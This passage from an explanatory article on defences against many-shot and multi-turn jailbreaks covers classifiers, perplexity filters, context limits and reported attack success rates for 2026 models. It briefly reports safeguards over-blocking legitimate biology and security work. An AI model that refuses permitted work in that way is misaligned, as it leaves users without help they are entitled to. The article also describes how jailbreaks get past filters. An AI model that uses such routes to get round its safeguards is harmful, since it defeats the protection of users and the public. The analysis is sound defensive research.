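The rule would also stop less than it seems to. A user can still paste a written dialogue into a single message, which worked about as well as separate turns on GPT-5.4. The rule also wouldn't help if the model gave a harmful answer earlier in a real conversation. Input sanitisation has the same limits, but it takes almost no resources, so it is probably worth doing.

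A company could also shorten the context window. This would block long attacks, but Anil and colleagues rejected the idea because users want long windows for legal files, books and large programs. A company might instead allow long documents but check a prompt more closely when it contains hundreds of short exchanges. This would inconvenience fewer people, although some legitimate few-shot prompts look much like these attacks.

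### Classifiers on the input and output

A separate classifier can check the prompt before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user. An input classifier can stop an attack early, but it has to detect harmful intent in a prompt that may be tens of thousands of tokens long. An output classifier that sees only the answer doesn't receive the demonstrations, so they can't influence it the way they influence the target model. But it may miss an answer that is harmful only in combination with the question.

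A perplexity filter on the input measures how improbable a text is. It catches the strange strings of characters that GCG produces, but it is less effective against harmful demonstrations because they are written in ordinary sentences. In tests by Chen and colleagues, such a filter reduced the success rate of many-shot attacks on Llama only from 63.5% to 56.5% on HarmBench.

Even an accurate classifier can flag mostly harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. At a threshold of 0.5, the one that Zhang and colleagues built missed 3.3% of harmful inputs and wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless ones. If a service received a million requests, of which 1,000 were harmful, a classifier with those error rates would catch 967 of the harmful requests and also flag about 24,000 harmless ones. About 24 of every 25 flagged requests would be harmless. This is a good reason to respond to moderate scores with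 something milder than a refusal, as the gated defence does.

OpenAI says it protects its GPT-6 Astra model with trained refusals, classifiers that run alongside the model, and later analysis to find and act against misuse. For GPT-5.6, it had added classifiers that detect cyberattacks from the model's activations. For Astra, it worked on the model's own refusals and on risks that become visible only across several conversations. It is also stricter with accounts it considers higher risk.

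Layers of defence help most when they fail on different requests. If a model wrongly answers 8 of 100 harmful requests and a classifier blocks 90% of those answers, fewer than one gets through on average. But the classifier will block a smaller share if the requests the model wrongly answers also tend to produce the answers that are hardest to detect as harmful.

Safeguards can inconvenience legitimate users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that a very broad range of biology questions caused Anthropic's service to switch from Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 4.8. Customers also had to let the company keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic points out that the same cybersecurity skill can serve attackers and defenders, so any boundary will block some legitimate work. The company has adjusted that boundary over time. According to its report on Claude Opus 5, the safeguards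 let users look for vulnerabilities in source code but still stop them from looking in compiled programs, which attackers do more often.

### Results for models released in 2026

Developers report how well recent models resist jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks in general, but not how attack success changes with the number of demonstrations. Their results therefore can't be compared directly with the 61% for Claude 2.0.

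OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as much more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer sequences of actions. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company credits new training methods, which suggests that training can still improve resistance a good deal, whether or not it changes the slope of the power law.

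Anthropic's results show less change. Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 on multi-turn tests. It gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but rarely refused harmless ones. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved its behaviour on claude.ai. These instructions are similar to the warning that worked on Claude 2.0, but are used in a working product. Anthropic also updated its multi-turn tests for Claude Sonnet 5 to follow changes in attackers' behaviour, so results from different generations may not be fully comparable.

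Cisco, which sells AI security products, found that single-message attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.7% on GPT-5.4, while multi-turn attacks succeeded 11.2% and 24.7% of the time. Two models with similar single-message results can therefore differ by a factor of two in conversation. Part of the increase from single-message to multi-turn attacks probably comes from the attacker getting more chances, and multi-turn attacks don't necessarily contain harmful demonstrations.

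In the same study, multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast had a success rate 45 points lower with reasoning turned on. The rest of the test stayed the same, so the setting is the likely cause. Users of a product built on Grok might be unable to tell which setting its developer chose.
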